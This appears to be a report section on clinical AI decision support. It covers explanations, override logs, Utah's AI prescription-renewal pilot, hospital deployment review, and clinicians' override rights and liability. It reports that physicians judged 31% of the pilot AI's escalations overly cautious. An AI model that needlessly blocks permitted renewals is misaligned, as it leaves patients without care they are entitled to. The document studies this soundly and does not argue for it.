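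Clinicians' preferences among explanations are a poor guide to which ones improve their decisions. Participants in Kayser and colleagues' study liked written reasons best and heat maps least. They thought the model with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the same classifier produced both sets of suggestions. Yet they handled wrong advice better with heat maps. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) cite another study in which the explanations clinicians rated as useful were not the ones that influenced them most.

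Asking a model to state its certainty is sensible, but whether this helps needs testing. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people checking factual claims relied on wrong advice just as much when explanations described the model's uncertainty. The task was not medical, and a simple, well-calibrated percentage might work better than a paragraph describing uncertainty.

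### The case for validation over explanation

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has never required the kind of understanding that explanations are meant to provide. Psychiatrists can justify prescribing lithium with clinical studies showing that it helps a particular group of patients, although nobody fully knows how it steadies mood. London holds that similar evidence should justify the use of software. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in 2021 that common explanation methods may not make individual decisions transparent, build trust in them or reveal bias in them, and should not replace rigorous validation.

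Lack and colleagues argue that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a wrong output might not lead a clinician to reject it. They want developers to stop showing users a language model's reasons. That may go too far where clinicians ignore accurate software. Hildt describes software in Copenhagen that analysed emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests. On recorded calls, it detected more cases than the dispatchers did, and faster. In a randomised trial, however, its alerts did not significantly increase the number of cardiac arrests that dispatchers recognised. Hildt thinks the lack of an explanation may have contributed, but no study has tested this, and the software's false alarms are another plausible reason.

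### The case for explanation

The best argument for explanations is that validation can miss a dangerous error. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* discusses a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia. It had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk, but these patients had died less often only because hospitals had given them intensive care. A doctor who used the model to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma.

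A test on more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the model's rule, because patients with asthma did survive more often. A prospective trial might have exposed the mistake, but only by sending people with asthma home on the model's advice. Someone who inspected the model's feature contributions could have found it without harming anyone. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a similar model, in which a priest's visit was a strong predictor of death in intensive care. Its predictions could fail if visiting habits changed.

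These examples support using explanations before deployment, when specialists have time to study a model's behaviour over many patients. They give less support to showing explanations to a busy clinician. To that clinician, a low risk score for one patient with asthma might look reasonable if the patient also had good oxygen levels.

Consent is a weaker reason to require an explanation of the software's calculations. Hildt argues that people need adequate knowledge of their options to decide autonomously, and that an unexplained output lets them choose only whether to rely on it. But patients accept lithium without knowing how it works. For most decisions, they would benefit more from knowing what part the software played, how often it is wrong and what the alternatives are. The argument is stronger when a recommendation depends on values. One of Hildt's four cases is a model that combines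 medical facts with ethical concepts to simulate moral decisions. A patient who cares more about staying at home than living longer needs to know if a recommendation is based on the opposite priority.

Accountability also doesn't require a full explanation. A doctor can defend using a tool by pointing to good evidence that it works for similar patients and showing how they considered this patient's circumstances. A persuasive explanation that doesn't reflect how the tool reached its answer could make responsibility less clear. For example, a hospital might blame a doctor for missing a clue in a heat map, even though the JAMA trial suggests that many colleagues would have missed it too.

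To contest a decision, a patient or clinician needs something specific to dispute. A record of the inputs might show, for example, that the software used another patient's kidney test. Such a record is close to the patient-specific information that the FDA recommends for exempt decision support, and software can provide it without explaining every calculation.

### Matching explanations to approval questions

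An explanation can be useful to a regulator but do little to help a clinician reject wrong advice. The table distinguishes between authorising a system, deciding whether to trust a single output, and investigating a failure.

| Explanation | Whether to authorise the system | Whether to trust it for this patient | How to investigate a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | Useful for finding shortcuts over many images | Suggest where to look, but are weak evidence that the output is right | Can show whether errors share an irrelevant region |
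| Feature contributions | Useful for finding implausible rules, such as the one about asthma | Can reveal a wrong input | Useful if different methods agree |
| Similar past cases | Can reveal mislabelled or unrepresentative data | Allow a direct comparison, if the model really used them | Can help trace an error to past cases |
| Stated uncertainty | Testable against actual error rates | Could identify outputs that need a second look, if well calibrated | Shows whether the system was confident when wrong |
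| Written reasons | Weak evidence of how the model works | Give claims to check against the record, but can persuade wrongly | Record what the clinician saw, but may not reveal the cause |

For the middle column, a manufacturer that presents explanations as a safeguard should have to test them. It could give clinicians the same right and wrong advice with and without the explanation, and report how often they rejected each. It could also make some explanations false. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes how researchers did this by shuffling the contributions of different features without telling the doctors. If doctors find the shuffled reasons as convincing as the real ones, the explanation is not helping them judge the dose.

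## Override records and staged pilots in routine care

Outside an experiment, a hospital usually has only a log of which AI outputs its clinicians accepted or rejected. Such a log is much weaker evidence than an experiment that clinicians are catching the AI's mistakes.

### What an override log records

An override log typically records what the software displayed, when, to whom, and whether the clinician accepted or rejected it. Many systems also ask the clinician to pick a reason from a menu. The log doesn't normally record whether the output was right, because nobody knew at the time. It also has no entries for problems the software failed to flag.

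The raw override rate can therefore mislead. Suppose two hospitals each use the same software on 1,000 cases, and it is wrong in 100 of them:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs overridden | 45 of 900 (5%) | 81 of 900 (9%) |
| Wrong outputs overridden | 40 of 100 (40%) | 4 of 100 (4%) |
| Override rate in the log | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| Wrong outputs that pass | 60 | 96 |

The two logs look the same, but Hospital B's clinicians catch almost none of the errors and are more likely to reject a right output than a wrong one. The log shows only the left-hand side of this equation:

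*override rate = share of outputs that are right × override rate for right outputs + share that are wrong × override rate for wrong outputs*

A hospital cannot work out the two override rates on the right from the total, even if it knows its software is wrong 10% of the time. It has to compare outputs with what later turned out to be true. Checking only the overridden cases would show that Hospital A caught 40 errors and Hospital B caught 4, but finding the 60 and 96 errors they missed means checking accepted outputs too. A falling override rate is also ambiguous, since either better software or less attentive clinicians could cause it.

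### Override rates for alerts and imaging software

Medication alerts have the longest record of overrides. Clinicians override an alert when they go ahead with an order despite a warning, for instance about an allergy or a drug interaction. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts.

In 2014, Nanji and colleagues also judged whether a sample of overrides was appropriate. Outpatient prescribers had overridden 52.6% of 157,483 alerts, and reviewers judged about half of the sampled overrides appropriate. Prescribers overrode allergy and kidney-related alerts almost equally often (77% and 78%), but the reviewers considered 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney ones. These two alert types are close to a real example of the two hospitals described above. The reviewers did not judge accepted alerts,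 so the study cannot show how often prescribers followed bad advice.

Inappropriate overrides can harm patients. Adrian Wong and colleagues examined 2,448 overridden medication alerts in intensive care in 2018 and judged 82% of the overrides appropriate. They found 16.5 actual or potential adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones.

Dismissals of sepsis warnings are harder to judge because the warnings predict something that may not have happened yet. In 2022, Henry and colleagues reported on five hospitals using TREWS, a warning system from Johns Hopkins University. Clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed 38% of those. Many of the other 62% were probably false alarms that clinicians were right to dismiss, but the dismissal rate alone doesn't show how many real cases they dismissed. The researchers later identified sepsis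 cases from patients' records and found that TREWS had flagged 82% of them.

Another sepsis study had the opposite gap, measuring whether warnings were correct but not how clinicians responded. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a widely used model from Epic, a medical records company. Only 12% of the hospital stays it flagged involved sepsis, and it missed 67% of all stays with sepsis. A clinician who dismissed every warning would have been right 88% of the time, but would also have dismissed every correct warning.

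For imaging, PRAIM's record of safety-net alerts is similarly incomplete. Radiologists rejected 52% of the alerts, but the study would have needed longer follow-up to show how many of those rejections were mistakes.

### Time, workload and unaided skill

Clinicians pay less attention to each alert as the number of alerts grows. In a 2017 study of 112 primary care clinicians, Ancker and colleagues found that the likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same visit. Repeated reminders for the same patient also lowered acceptance. Installing a new warning system may therefore weaken clinicians' responses to a hospital's existing ones, and this effect would not appear in the new system's log.

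Adams and colleagues found in 2022 that patients were less likely to die when a clinician confirmed their TREWS alert within three hours than when confirmation took longer. The study was not randomised, and clinicians may respond faster when a patient's illness is more obvious or the ward is less busy.

To override software effectively, clinicians also need to be able to do the task without it, and regular use may erode that ability. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced AI to highlight polyps. Experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards, a fall of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

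Loss of skill is a plausible explanation, but the study compared two periods, so changes in patients or workload could account for some of the fall. If doctors did lose skill, two safeguards are weaker. Doctors are less able to check the software against their own judgement, and if a fault forces the hospital to switch the software off, care may be worse than it was before the software was introduced.

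### Reviews that failed

A reviewer can notice an error and still let it through. Fortune reported in July 2025 that an AI-generated summary had wrongly listed diabetes and suspected heart disease for a London patient, who was then invited to diabetes screening. His practice required a person to check such summaries. According to the practice, the reviewer had spotted the mistake and started correcting it, but was distracted and saved the original version. That review might well have been logged as an approval.

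Several reviewers in a row can fail to stop the same error. In *The Digital Doctor* (2015), Robert Wachter describes how a teenager at a San Francisco hospital received 38½ antibiotic tablets instead of one because a doctor had entered the dose in the wrong unit. The software, which was conventional rather than AI, correctly warned of an overdose. The doctor and then a pharmacist overrode the warning, having seen many that didn't matter. A nurse doubted the dose but trusted the barcode scanner, which could only confirm that the tablets matched the mistaken order. The patient had a seizure but survived.

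Sometimes the workload leaves no time for a review. ProPublica reported in 2023 that over two months, doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 payment claims flagged by software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said that the process sped up payment for routine tests and did not deny anyone care. These were decisions about payment, but staff could approve software's output just as quickly in any organisation that counts a signature as a review.

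### How Utah's prescription pilot works

Utah is testing whether a record of physicians' reviews can justify removing most of those reviews. Doctronic, a company that offers an AI health chatbot and video visits with doctors, launched a service there in January 2026 that renews existing prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce calls it the first state-approved programme in the country to let AI legally take part in renewal decisions (*Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026).

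The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the terms. The parties signed it in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. The state agreed not to enforce certain licensing and telehealth rules for 12 months. The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but may not start a drug or change a dose.

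The original list had about 190 drugs, including statins, blood pressure tablets, antidepressants, inhalers and contraceptives. It excluded controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. That last exclusion is doubtful because the list included metformin for diabetes and levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid. The same memorandum says kidney tests are relevant to metformin and mentions thyroid tests among the useful information in a full health record.

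A renewal goes through several steps:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network that holds pharmacy records.
3. The chatbot asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
4. The software applies clinical guidelines and either recommends renewal or escalates the case to a doctor.

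The AI system must escalate a case if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, information conflicts, the case falls outside the guidelines, or the patient may have a complication from the drug. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see on the prescription that it came from an AI system, and they can send a renewal back to a Doctronic doctor.

### Three phases and the conditions for moving between them

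The agreement is a detailed example of staged authorisation. In phase one, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, the AI sends renewals directly and physicians review every decision afterwards. In phase three, they review 5–10% of renewals each month, analyse escalated cases every quarter and assess the whole system once a year.

Sources disagree about phase two. HLTH (2026) and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describe it as a check of 10% of cases. The signed agreement requires retrospective review of every decision for the next 1,000 patients, and an April 2026 letter from the state also describes physician review soon after each prescription. The agreement is the better authority, and the 10% figure probably comes from the sampling in phase three.

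The condition for leaving phase one has changed. The agreement set phase one at the first 250 patients. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now advances separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the state has approved the move. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes a condition closer to the current rule than to the agreement, 250 renewals for each class of drug.

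This is an improvement, because 250 successful statin renewals would be weak evidence of safety for blood thinners. But 250 cases are still too few to find rare mistakes. If one renewal in 1,000 were dangerous, a set of 250 would have a 78% chance of containing none. The 1,000 patients in phase two would help, and for many long-term drugs a review within a day or two could still prevent harm. In phase three, physicians would review no more than one in ten of the dangerous renewals.

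The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no passing thresholds. For a later pilot with Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, the Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000.

### The first results

Results from the first five months of Utah's AI prescribing pilot came out in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. A second physician then reviewed those cases. At least one physician considered renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the AI recommended it. Physicians judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious, according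 to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

For every 1,000 requests, these figures would mean:

| AI's decision | Physicians' judgement | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal (720) | First physician agreed | 655 |
| | Only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| | Neither agreed | 22 |
| Escalated (280) | Appropriate | 193 |
| | Overly cautious | 87 |

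Without review, the pharmacy would have received all 720 renewals, including the 22 that neither physician approved on the information available. A request for more information doesn't mean the renewal would have harmed the patient. Doctronic rated the disagreements it reported in the first months as between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

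The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare, and their employer benefits when they agree. Even with independent reviewers, 91% agreement would not prove safety, because it is the same measurement as a 9% override rate. Both hypothetical hospitals above would have reported 91.5% agreement.

The second review also inflates the 97% figure. Only cases in which the first physician hesitated got a second opinion, so the second physician could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A second physician checking the 655 approved renewals would probably have questioned some of them.

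The physician reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so both could miss the same thing. Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy dispensed, but it doesn't reliably show falling kidney function, a recent pregnancy, or a hospital letter telling the patient to stop a drug. If the patient doesn't mention these, the AI and the reviewer may agree on a renewal that the patient's regular doctor would refuse. Automation bias could raise agreement further if the reviewers saw the AI's recommendation before making their own.

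State officials told the medical board that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, according to the State of Utah's slides, *Healthcare AI*. The comparison is useful because two doctors often differ on whether a renewal needs a blood test first. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy expects companies to publish such a baseline alongside their disagreement rates. The comparison would still not detect mistakes that the AI and both doctors share.

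A stronger test would have independent physicians decide each case from the full medical record before seeing the AI's answer, and would follow patients for adverse events. The state has started an independent evaluation. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but physicians had reviewed every renewal up to that point, so the absence of reports reflects the safety of the AI and a physician together.

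Doctronic's application also cited an earlier study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The company's founders co-authored the study, and planning urgent-care treatment is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for another three months.

### The dispute over removing the physician's review

In a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April to suspend the programme immediately. The board had learned of the programme only after its launch. The letter argued that each renewal is a clinical decision that requires considering the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

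The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that a physician was reviewing every renewal, that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, and that the AI had to make its own assessment each time. They added that the board's role was advisory and invited it to examine the results. The reply was reasonable about the risk in April but did less to address the board's concern about later phases, when a physician would review the prescription afterward or not at all.

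The state's memorandum of 6 May makes a better argument, that ordinary renewals often get little scrutiny. Covering doctors approve them from a queue, and Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without a doctor's authorisation. The memorandum concedes that a pharmacist may know the patient and that missing records matter most in chronic disease, which the pilot covers. It also argues that missed medication causes many deaths, so delays in renewal are also risky. At the time of its early update, the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, so it is unknown how much the pilot reduces those delays.

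The memorandum considered requiring access to the patient's health record or a free video visit before any renewal. It rejected this because perhaps a fifth of Utah adults have no primary care provider. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic offer both options and record why patients decline them. It proposed stricter rules for some drugs:

- Doctronic should remove flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, from the list.
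- Patients taking the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel should answer questions about bleeding before every refill, see a physician at about 90 days and have current laboratory results on file.
- The AI should never renew a short, tapering course of steroids.
- Patients taking the diuretic chlorthalidone should have a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill.

The list no longer includes flecainide or butalbital, a barbiturate used for headaches. The changes respond to specific criticisms from members of the medical and pharmacy boards, which suggests that involving the boards earlier would have improved the original list.

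In a letter to the board on 25 June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine specialists, opposed any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence of safety, effectiveness and fairness. It argued that agreement rates do not establish safety across different patients and drugs, and that the cases physicians questioned were a reason to keep physicians involved. It wanted evaluators to look for missed problems, wrong refusals and worse results for disadvantaged groups. The independent evaluation could address some of these concerns only if it examines patients' outcomes as well as Doctronic's decision records.

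The College also asked who would be responsible if a patient came to harm. Doctronic's terms of service had disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The May memorandum proposed removing the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals. The state now says that companies in its pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must have insurance or set aside funds for claims. Every prescription also carries a licensed physician's name, which gives patients someone to hold responsible, but in the later phases that physician may never have seen the case.

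Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after physicians found some escalations too cautious. The agreement rates were measured at the cautious setting and might not apply after such a change. The state says it isn't rushing to reduce caution. Utah's agreement waives only state rules, and federal oversight remains unsettled. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the company's executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission, and some experts believe the service falls under the agency's authority.

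### New pilots since August 2026

Utah expanded the programme in October 2026, before publishing any results from Doctronic renewals issued without prior review. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) lists three additions: first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. All three could eventually operate without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

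The state has also changed how it supervises pilots. A medical board working group now discusses proposals with officials before approval, and outside evaluators will vet new applications. Doctronic's original 12-month term ran until October 2026, and the state says any extension requires its approval.

The acne pilot, run by Nolla Health, goes beyond renewals because the AI assesses the patient and chooses a first treatment. It may prescribe only certain creams and gels, and must block or escalate cases involving minors, severe acne, pregnancy or breastfeeding. At first, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. The company can apply for lighter review if, across hundreds of cases, physicians agree with the AI at least 95% of the time and the AI misses no "hard stops", the conditions that should block a prescription. A serious adverse event would return the service to full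 physician review.

The 95% requirement is lower than Legion's, which is defensible because a poorly chosen acne cream usually does less harm than a wrong psychiatric prescription. The rule on hard stops matters more for safety, but it is a strong test only if enough cases trigger one. Several hundred acne patients might include only three or four who are pregnant, and even if the AI identified all of them, that would be little evidence of how reliably it would identify others.

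## How hospitals decide what to deploy and who may overrule it

Utah's officials set the conditions for reducing review in their pilots, but most hospitals must set their own. The maker of an authorised product may have tested it on younger patients, on different scanners or in wards with more nurses. Other decision support reaches hospitals without a device regulator checking it, because it meets the four US criteria or because the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules.

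### Intake and risk tier

A review starts when someone asks to use a tool. Duke Health in North Carolina has a central committee that registers algorithms that could affect patient care, and Bedoya and colleagues reported in 2022 that it was managing 52 models. The committee sorts tools largely by where their logic comes from. Scores that are already part of standard care get the least scrutiny, rules based on clinicians' consensus get more, and models that learned from data get the most. This order reflects how much evidence usually exists before a tool arrives. It doesn't account for autonomy, so a model that learned from data gets the most scrutiny whether it advises a doctor or acts alone.

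Stanford Health Care focuses more on what happens after a tool produces its output. In 2024 Callahan and colleagues described its assessments, which cover ethical concerns, cost, technical feasibility and a plan for monitoring. Reviewers also simulate how useful the tool would be given the staff available to respond. Two of the six tools described in the paper had moved to planning and implementation.

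The simulation matters because an accurate tool can help few patients on an understaffed ward. Suppose software flags 40 patients a day, ten of whom need urgent help, and one nurse has time to see ten of the 40. If she picks them at random, she will reach, on average, two or three of the patients who need her. Four nurses would reach all ten. A simulation can estimate the effect of staffing before anyone uses the tool, but it has to assume how nurses will respond to a false alert.

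### Silent running on local data

In Duke's next phase, the model runs on current patients while clinicians cannot see its output. A silent test like this exposed a problem at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, where Kwong and colleagues (2022) had developed a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction. Its AUC fell from 0.90 in the original test to 0.50, no better than guessing, in the first silent test. The team traced the fall to changes in the patients' ages, in which kidney was affected and in the image format. After they corrected these problems, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent tests.

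The hospital didn't foresee the failure, even though it had built that model itself. None of the predictions reached patient care, so no clinician had to catch the errors.

Small hospitals may struggle to run an adequate silent test. To estimate a sensitivity of about 80% to within five percentage points, a hospital needs roughly 250 patients who have the condition. If 7% of its patients develop sepsis, it needs about 3,500 admissions. A hospital with 200 admissions a month would need almost 18 months, and the vendor might have updated the model by then. Such hospitals could pool their results, provided they use the same version of the model and check for large differences between sites.

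The U.S. Chamber of Commerce has asked the FDA for examples of when this kind of "shadow" evaluation gives reliable evidence of performance, risk and fit with clinical workflow. Shadow evaluation can measure how many alerts a ward would receive, but not how nurses would respond to them.

### Limited release

Duke then tests a tool's effectiveness in a limited release before allowing general use. Kaiser Permanente took a similar approach in Northern California with software that warns when a hospital patient may deteriorate within hours. It introduced the software in 19 hospitals at different times, which let Escobar and colleagues (2020) compare patients who triggered alerts with similar patients at hospitals that didn't have it yet. The risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower with the software (confidence interval 10% to 22%).

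Kaiser sent the alerts to nurses working remotely, who reviewed them and contacted ward staff when they thought a patient needed attention. This gave the job of rejecting false alerts to people who had time for it. The result therefore applies to the software and the remote nurses together, and a hospital that bought only the software could not expect the same benefit. The study wasn't randomised, so other improvements in care may also explain some of the difference.

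In *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), all affiliated with the company healthPrecision, propose widening a system's permissions in three steps. The system would first flag problems, then make recommendations that people review, and finally act within narrow limits under continued supervision. They don't specify how much evidence should justify each step, so a hospital would have to set those thresholds before the pilot begins. Otherwise, enthusiasm for the tool could influence them.

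### Monitoring and withdrawal

The University of Michigan's hospital switched off Epic's sepsis model in April 2020. Finlayson and colleagues later explained that the COVID-19 pandemic had changed the hospital's patients and that the model was producing spurious alerts. A study of 24 US hospitals found that daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% as the pandemic arrived, although the number of patients fell by 35%.

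A slow fall in sensitivity is harder to see than a sudden rise in alerts, so the hospital also has to check the tool's outputs against patients' later outcomes. Someone needs the authority to withdraw the tool without waiting for the next committee meeting, and staff need a way to work without the tool.

Each step answers different questions about the people and the software:

| Step | Autonomy | Effect on decisions | Override |
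|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Reviewers ask who will act on the output | Stanford simulates it from staff capacity | Reviewers can ask who may reject the output, but cannot test it |
| Silent running | The software has none, because nobody sees its output | Cannot be measured | Cannot be tested |
| Limited release | The hospital can keep a person between the output and the patient, as Kaiser did | Comparison with other sites can measure it | Staff can reject real outputs, and reviewers can check whether they were right |
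| Monitoring | The hospital can restrict or extend the role | Changes over time may show growing reliance | Managers can switch off the whole tool, as Michigan did |

### The Joint Commission's guidance

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. The guidance has seven elements: governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training. It recommends closer monitoring for tools that inform or drive clinical decisions.

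The guidance is voluntary and isn't an accreditation standard. It gives hospitals a useful list of responsibilities, but a hospital could have a policy for every element and still not know how often its clinicians reject wrong outputs. The two organisations said practical playbooks and a voluntary certification would follow. URAC, another accreditor, launched a healthcare AI programme in 2025, with separate tracks for developers and users. The value of either scheme will depend on whether assessors ask for local results or only for documents.

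### What developers must disclose

Hospitals need information from developers to carry out these reviews. A US rule that took effect in January 2025 entitles them to some of it. Makers of federally certified health record software must provide 31 items of information about each predictive tool they supply with the software. These include the tool's purpose, inputs, training data, performance, fairness checks and maintenance, and the uses the developer warns against. The rule covers tools that fall outside FDA oversight, so it partly fills the gap left by the decision support exemption.

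The gap remains wide because developers may mark some items, including external validation, as unavailable. The rule also doesn't require a company to fill in the list for another company's tool that a hospital connects to its records. A blank entry is still useful because it shows a reviewer which test the hospital must do itself.

In December 2025 the federal health IT office proposed to remove the requirement for these disclosures as part of a broader cut to its certification requirements. The change would reduce the burden on developers. Clinicians may seldom open the information, but its main reader is a hospital's review committee, which may need it only once for each version. Without the rule, a hospital would have to demand the information in its contract, which is easier for a large health system than for a rural hospital.

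In June 2026 the AMA's delegates voted to work towards standards for evidence, validation and explainability in AI decision support, so that physicians can understand and evaluate its output (Physicians Practice, 2026). Professional standards could replace part of the federal rule, but the AMA cannot compel vendors to follow them.

### How many hospitals test locally

Many hospitals don't do all of this testing. Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey answered by 2,425 hospitals, roughly half of US acute care hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, and most of these hospitals got the models from the company that supplied their health record system. Of the hospitals that used models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own health system's data and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals with higher operating margins and hospitals in larger systems were more likely to test.

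A federal analysis of the 2024 survey gave higher figures, with 82% of users evaluating accuracy and 74% bias. Hospitals reported on themselves in both surveys, and a "yes" could mean anything from a full silent trial to a brief look at past records. Hospitals that didn't respond may also test less than those that did.

### What clinicians say about checking outputs

*Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry* (Mihut, Pantea and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 287 people in Romania about AI in dental care. About half were dental professionals, a quarter were lawyers, and the rest were forensic doctors, healthcare administrators and patient representatives. About 88% said they would not trust a recommendation if they couldn't verify its reasoning, and 74% said they would avoid using AI while legal liability was unclear.

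Few respondents seemed prepared to do the verifying. Only 25% had attended a course or conference on AI, and the median score for familiarity with AI testing standards was 2 out of 10. Their stated caution also fits poorly with the dermatology experiment, where physicians often accepted CORA's wrong answer when a citation appeared to support it. People may sincerely refuse to trust an answer they cannot verify but still accept too little evidence as verification.

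The survey cannot establish how common these views are, even in Romania. The researchers chose which groups to approach, and they couldn't calculate a response rate because institutions passed the invitation on. Two-thirds of respondents came from the Bucharest region. The questions were about attitudes, so the answers don't show how often anyone checked or rejected a real output.

In 2023 the American union National Nurses United asked 1,042 registered nurses more directly about override, the Wall Street Journal reported. About 24% said an algorithm had prompted them to make a choice they believed was against a patient's interests. Of those nurses, 17% said they could override it, 34% said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor, and 31% said they were not allowed to. These percentages may not apply to nurses in general, because the union campaigns on this issue and nurses with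 complaints may have been more likely to respond. But they do show that some hospitals don't let the nurse caring for a patient override the algorithm.

### Who may overrule whom

Physicians usually have the most freedom to reject an AI system's output, because they are responsible for diagnosis and treatment. A nurse's freedom depends more on hospital protocol. The Wall Street Journal described a California cancer nurse who believed a sepsis alert was wrong because her patient's leukaemia explained the abnormal blood count. She could override the alert with a doctor's approval but said she would face discipline if she was wrong. Although the software had no formal autonomy, the protocol made its alert hard to refuse, and she took the required blood sample.

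A hospital could let nurses pause an automated order until a doctor has reviewed it. This would protect patients from a wrong order without requiring the nurse to prove the software wrong. For urgent treatments such as antibiotics for sepsis, the pause would also need a time limit, since delaying treatment can cause harm too.

Managers can withdraw a tool, limit who uses it or change its threshold. They generally shouldn't decide an individual patient's treatment, and many US states restrict businesses' control over doctors' clinical judgement. Managers can still indirectly influence whether staff override a tool. For instance, a target for following sepsis alerts would discourage staff from rejecting false ones.

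Patients can refuse treatment, but they can challenge an AI output only if they know about it. A patient representative told an FDA advisory committee that about 91% of patients in a recent survey wanted to know when AI is used in their care, MedTech Dive reported. In the Romanian survey, 84% supported a legal duty to tell patients when AI contributes to treatment decisions. California already requires healthcare providers to label AI-generated messages about a patient's health and explain how to contact a person, though contacting someone won't necessarily get the patient a second reading of a scan. Messages reviewed by a licensed professional are exempt.

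Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, examine tuberculosis screening in Tanzania, where software can read chest X-rays at sites with no trained reader. They argue that patients there, and in similar programmes in Zambia, have no formal way to ask for a human check. They want developers and health systems to build in human override from the start. The paper is conceptual and reports no patient interviews, so how much patients know remains uncertain. A right to request a check would also help least the people with a false negative result, who have little reason to question it. The right would be of little use at sites without a radiologist unless someone elsewhere can read the image.

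### Protection for clinicians who reject an output

Few legal protections specifically cover clinicians who override AI. Senator Edward Markey's Right to Override Act, a federal bill, would require healthcare organisations to let clinicians override AI outputs and would prohibit retaliation against those who do. Older laws help in some cases. California, for example, bars hospitals from retaliating against staff who report concerns about the quality of care, but that law applies more clearly to a nurse who reports a faulty alert than to one who ignores it.

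Hospital policy could give staff some protection now, though it would not stop patients from suing. It could state who may override each tool, allow them to give only a short reason, and prohibit discipline for a reasonable override that turns out to be wrong. It should also protect staff who reasonably accept a tool's advice that turns out to be wrong, since excusing only overrides would encourage them to reject good advice.

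### Liability for following or rejecting advice

A malpractice claim in the United States generally depends on whether a doctor failed to provide the care that a reasonably competent colleague would have provided, and whether that failure injured the patient. A doctor is therefore not automatically negligent for following wrong advice from software or rejecting correct advice. But a court judges her decision after the outcome is known. The patient's lawyer can ask why she trusted the software if she followed it, or point to a warning on her screen if she didn't.

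Two experiments suggest how jurors might judge doctors who accept or reject AI advice. Tobia and colleagues (2021) gave about 2,000 US adults descriptions of a doctor who did one or the other before a patient came to harm. Participants judged the doctor more reasonable for accepting advice to give standard care, but rejecting advice to give unusual care had no similar effect.

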